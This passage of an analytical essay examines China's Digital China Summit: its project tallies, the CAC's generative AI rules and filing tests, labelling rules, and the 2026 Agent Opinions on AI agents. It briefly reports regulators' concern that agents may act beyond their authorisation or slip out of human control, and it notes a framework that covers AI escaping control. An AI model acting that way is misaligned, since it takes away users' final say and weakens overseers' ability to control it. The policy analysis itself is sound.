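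The 455 projects may not all have been signed contracts either. 海峡都市报 describes them as *qianyue duijie*, "signed and matched", and *duijie* can mean that the parties have only been put in touch. Companies signed 50 of the projects, worth 50.5 billion yuan, at the main provincial ceremony. Even a signed project may not commit anyone to build anything. Fuzhou Daily's *Fuzhou Inks 22 Key Digital Economy Projects Worth RMB 19 Billion* (2026) includes cooperation agreements with a maritime agency and with another city among the 22 "projects" that Fuzhou signed that year.

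Zhou and Chen (2024), in *32个重点项目总投资594亿元*, describe how Fuzhou officials push each signed project to a firm local commitment, then to construction and finally to production. Companies spend the money over years. Fujian's separate list of key digital projects for 2024 was worth 131 billion yuan in total, of which companies planned to spend 27.2 billion that year, according to the Fujian Investment Promotion Center's *Fujian’s digital economy key projects total investment reaching 131 billion yuan* (2024).

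The more than 500 business opportunities listed in 2026 are at an even earlier stage, since each entry is only an invitation to negotiate. The list covers needs and possible projects at the industry, provincial, local and cross-regional levels. A new matchmaking area in the exhibition let companies look for partners. This could help AI firms find out what customers want before they build it.

Little has been published on what became of the projects signed at the summits. Digital China Summit's *Digital Achievements Unveiled at the Summit!* (2025) counts 904 projects that Fuzhou signed over eight summits, worth 776.9 billion yuan, but doesn't give the number completed. People's Daily reports that Fujian has "launched" more than 3,000 projects as a result of the summits, but "launched" could mean anything from announced to operating. The closest thing to a progress report is from Zhangzhou,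 a city in southern Fujian. All 14 of its major provincial digital projects were under way in 2025, with 2.45 billion yuan invested, according to Minnan Daily's *Zhangzhou Leads Fujian in Launch Rate of Major Provincial Digital Economy Projects* (2026). But those projects come from a provincial investment list, and no similar public tally appears to exist for the 455 projects from the summit.

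## The governance sessions and China's AI rules

The 2023 summit opened on 27 April, during a public consultation on China's first rules for generative AI. The CAC had published a draft on 11 April and was taking comments until 10 May. CAC director Zhuang Rongwen spoke at the opening ceremony. Press reports of his speech mention a remark on data security but nothing about the draft. The reports may be incomplete, but he probably said little or nothing about it, because a comment from the regulator on a rule still open for consultation would have been news.

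The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures, in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Four of the seven agencies had also hosted the summit. The final rules were much milder than the draft, which would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. They require providers to take "effective measures" to improve data quality and set no deadline for retraining. The summit may not have influenced these changes, since companies and academics had criticised the draft publicly and the CAC took comments by email and post.

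### How filing reaches an exhibited product

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The measures therefore cover Ant's assistants in Alipay but exempt many exhibits in Fuzhou, including an assistant that only a company's own staff can use.

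Providers have four main duties:

- **Content:** output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite subversion, promote terrorism or discriminate.
- **Training data:** it must come from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and include personal information only with consent or on another legal basis.
- **Users:** providers must protect what users type in, handle complaints and take steps to stop minors from becoming over-reliant on the service.
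- **Assessment and filing:** a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. In practice this takes in most public chatbots.

To file, a provider describes its training data and submits its own safety tests to the CAC's provincial office, which checks them and passes the case to Beijing. The national cybersecurity standards committee published the technical requirements in February 2024. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it should answer. The 5 per cent limit discourages companies from passing the test with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

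In 2024, Ant exhibited assistants built on its Bailing model, which it had already filed. A company that builds an application on a filed model can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office, and the application must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services and another 105 registered applications. The rules therefore apply to an exhibited product mainly through its underlying model. Filing is close to a licence to open a service to the public, but it doesn't establish that the service works well. For a medical assistant, the tests would be more likely to detect banned political content than a referral to the wrong department.

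### Labels and the 2025 campaign

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The labelling rules, which the CAC and three other agencies published that March, require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the metadata label. A company that uses a digital human in a livestream, like the ones shown in the 2023 exhibition, now has to tell viewers that the figure is artificial.

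On 30 April 2025, the second day of the summit, the CAC announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted services that had skipped filing, tools for cloning faces and voices without consent, and missing labels. The second targeted rumours, impersonation, pornography and fake accounts. The overlap with the summit was probably accidental. The CAC had already listed AI misuse among its campaigns for the year in February, and it announced this one through a notice to internet offices across the country. Press accounts of the summit don't mention the campaign.

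### The sub-forum on agents

The 2026 sub-forum on agent innovation and governance was the summit session most directly connected to rule-making. The CAC and MIIT hosted it on the afternoon of 29 April, and CAICT organised it. 数字中国建设峰会 lists it at just over two hours, under a slogan that translates roughly as "led by intelligence, governed together". The planned agenda was addresses by leaders, keynotes, a release of results and an exchange of views. The programme doesn't name any speakers or describe the results.

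That entry appears to be the only public record of the session. People's Daily counted more than 100 policies, reports, standards and technical solutions released at the summit, but its overview does not mention the sub-forum. The Fujian Provincial People's Government (2026) lists the CAC among twelve ministries and agencies that presented more than 30 major policies, reports and standards, but does not connect any of these documents to agents.

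CAICT's other work suggests what its staff may have wanted to discuss. On 21 April it began its first governance tests of agent "skills", according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering centre for industrial control security. A skill is a packaged set of tools, data or services that an agent can call on, such as a module for searching a company's records. As skills spread, people found that some did tasks wrongly, cost too much, had unclear limits or created security holes. CAICT's tests had 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items, covering whether a skill works as intended, whether an agent can call on it in a controlled way and whether it complies with the rules. The tests would have suited the "release of results" eight days later, but there is no evidence that CAICT presented them.

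The subject was not new to the CAC either. Zhuang Rongwen also chairs the World Internet Conference, an international body for discussing internet policy, and spoke at its Hong Kong summit on 13 April, according to WIPO's *IP Empower the Digital and Intelligent Future* (2026). The next day's forum on agents was to cover standards and security governance (World Internet Conference, 2026). Work on the risks had begun by the previous September, when China Telecom, Huawei, Ant Group, a police research institute and several universities released the paper described in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025).

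### The Agent Opinions

On 8 May 2026, nine days after the sub-forum, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued the Agent Opinions. The Agent Opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously, in the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. The definition sets no minimum level of capability or independence, so it would cover both a phone assistant that orders a taxi and software that runs a warehouse.

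In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed three risks to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions: privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. An ordinary chatbot can give a harmful answer, but an agent on a phone may be able to read messages, open a banking app and make a payment before the phone's owner notices a mistake.

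The main safeguards concern who makes a decision. The agencies divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that it may make on its own. As an illustration, an agent booking a train journey might look up times freely, buy a ticket once the user approves, and leave any change to the payment password to the user. Users keep the right to know what an agent is doing and to make the final decision, and the agent must stay within its authorisation.

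*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of reporting by the business magazine Caixin, lists further safeguards. Agents must not use their data advantage or humanlike manner to spread harmful values or exploit users. Companies should guard against addiction and emotional dependence among children and older people. The authorities are exploring a registration platform for agents and encourage industry bodies to discipline companies that hide defects or advertise falsely. The agencies also want better tools for detecting and stopping an agent's non-compliant behaviour and recovering from the damage.

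The Opinions also promote agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 typical application scenarios in scientific research, industry, consumption, public well-being and social governance. These are five of the six areas in the "AI+" policy; the sixth is global cooperation. State media headlines differed in emphasis. Xinhua's includes both "regulate" and "boost", while *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, mentions only promotion.

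The scenarios include manufacturing, transport, finance, education and health care. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) adds the courts and online government. The list shows where the government wants agents used, but it is weaker evidence that they are safe there, because a mistake could do serious harm in several of these fields. The agencies do ask for a gradual approach that starts with easier uses.

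Like the "AI+" opinions, the Agent Opinions have less legal force than the Interim Measures, which companies must follow, and they create no fines. A company that lets its agent leak personal data would still face penalties under the Personal Information Protection Law, and the Interim Measures still cover agents that generate content for the public. Some of the safeguards may become binding later, since the agencies support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, the media and public security. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in the Caixin digest, describes the Opinions as a supporting document for "AI+", aimed mainly at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms. Wang expects laws on particular risks to follow.

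The first standards came within two months. Zhu (2026) reports in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* on a national series of standards for connecting agents made by different companies. It covers how an agent proves its identity, describes its abilities, finds other agents, works with them and uses tools. The series has the code GB/Z, which China uses for guidance documents, so following it is voluntary. CAICT's vice-president, Wang Zhiqin, said in July that the "internet of agents" was still at an early, exploratory stage.

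### Law, data and the missing risks

Renmin University's sub-forum on large models, agents and foreign-related law was scheduled for five hours on 29 April, longer than the CAC's and with more room for debate. It included a round table and the unveiling of a plaque, which usually marks the opening of a new institution. The university's law school, its Fuzhou research institute and a provincial electronics group organised it. "Foreign-related law" is a Chinese term for legal matters with a foreign element, such as cross-border contracts, investment and sanctions.

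The programme lists no topics for the session. Lawyers would have had reason to discuss two recent developments, though neither necessarily came up. A few days before the summit, China's foreign investment review office had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The Supreme People's Court had also just said it was drafting an opinion on how judges should handle disputes involving AI.

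The China Information Association treated trustworthy AI mainly as a matter of data. Its exchange on the morning of 30 April was called "From Reliable Data to Trustworthy AI", with a subtitle about AI's data foundations. The committee behind a cybersecurity conference helped to organise it, and the plan included launching a competition. Reliable data helps because a model trained on wrong medical records will give wrong advice, but it does much less to stop an agent from exceeding its authority.

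Other parts of the programme dealt with security more practically. A side event covered AI for cyber defence, and one task in the innovation contest was to use large models to analyse forged text in images, which could help detect fraud.

The rules and sessions covered four kinds of safety, namely content, data, misuse and the control of agents. The Interim Measures deal mostly with content and data, and the labelling rules and the 2025 campaign with misuse. The Agent Opinions add the control of agents, which was presumably also the subject of the CAC's sub-forum. The association's session was about data. Renmin's session may have touched on all four, but this isn't clear from its title.

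There is no record of anyone at these sessions raising catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The "loss of control" in the CAC's explanation refers to the behaviour of individual agents. The Agent Opinions also mention "systemic risks", but Sinocism's translation of the principles does not define the term. No speeches from the sub-forum are available, so someone may have raised the subject there without anyone reporting it.

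Chinese officials do discuss such risks elsewhere. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee and the national internet emergency centre published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI could escape human control. They released it during the national cybersecurity week, where the companies and universities also launched their paper on agents. The lack of such discussion in Fuzhou may therefore reflect the summit's purpose, which is largely to promote technology and investment.

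### Whether the summit influences the rules

The summit could help to shape AI rules, it could publicise rules that officials have already drafted, or the two could simply fall close together on the calendar. Dates alone don't settle this, as the record of major documents shows:

| Document | Published | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft generative AI rules | 11 April 2023 | 16 days before |
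| Interim Measures | 13 July 2023 | 11 weeks after |
| AI labelling rules | 14 March 2025 | More than 6 weeks before |
| Campaign against AI misuse | 30 April 2025 | During the summit |
| "AI+" opinions | 26 August 2025 | Nearly 4 months after |
| Guidelines on large models in government | 10 October 2025 | More than 5 months after |
| "AI+ manufacturing" opinions | 7 January 2026 | 16 weeks before |
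| Agent Opinions | 8 May 2026 | 9 days after |

Three of the eight came within about two weeks of a summit, more than an even spread over the year would produce. But this selection of eight is not exhaustive, and the CAC had already listed one of the three, the campaign, months earlier.

All three issuers of the Agent Opinions also hosted the 2026 summit, and two of them hosted the sub-forum. This overlap is not strong evidence that the summit matters to AI policy, because these agencies often work together on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, for example, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* in October 2025, with no summit near that date. Any major AI policy is likely to come from some of the summit's hosts, whether or not the summit matters.

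The nine-day gap suggests that the sub-forum did not shape the text. Three agencies had to agree on a document that covers technology, standards, safety and 19 areas of use, which normally takes months. Finished texts also take days to publish. The State Council (2025) released its "AI+" opinions five days after finalising them, and MIIT (2026) took thirteen days to release the opinions on manufacturing. If the Agent Opinions followed a similar schedule, the agencies finished them between 25 April and 3 May, around the time of the sub-forum. The Labour Day holiday, from 1 to 5 May, left only three full working days between the session and publication, which was hardly enough time to rethink the policy, though small edits were possible.

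People who attended could still have influenced the text earlier. CAICT advises MIIT throughout the year, and large companies have many other ways to reach regulators. The summit may help maintain these relationships, but that would not show that a session in Fuzhou changed the rules.

Publicity is a better explanation, since releasing policy is one of the summit's official purposes. Officials who knew that the Opinions were coming could have used the sub-forum to prepare companies for them. But the CAC didn't publish the text in Fuzhou, where it would have had a large audience of companies. The CAC official who explained the background to the Opinions cited the "AI+" policy and a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping had called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, but didn't mention the sub-forum.

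The CAC handled its international proposal on agents differently. It launched the proposal on 17 July 2026 at the main forum of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) reports. The CAC's text calls for common ways to identify agents, open and non-discriminatory standards, and shared infrastructure, so that agents from different countries can work together. Shanghai suited an international proposal because representatives of 29 countries had signed up to a new World AI Cooperation Organization there the evening before, according to People's Daily's account of the conference, and the UN secretary-general was attending.

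The choice of Shanghai shows how the CAC acts when it wants to launch a document at a conference, and there is no sign that it did this with the Agent Opinions in Fuzhou. The choice doesn't show that Fuzhou is unimportant for domestic policy, because the two events have different audiences. The sub-forum most likely prepared companies for a policy that was almost finished, though coincidence remains possible. A speech from the session that previewed the three kinds of decision would greatly strengthen the case that the sub-forum was publicizing the policy. Evidence that the summit shaped the rules would have to be different, such as a draft that changed after 29 April.
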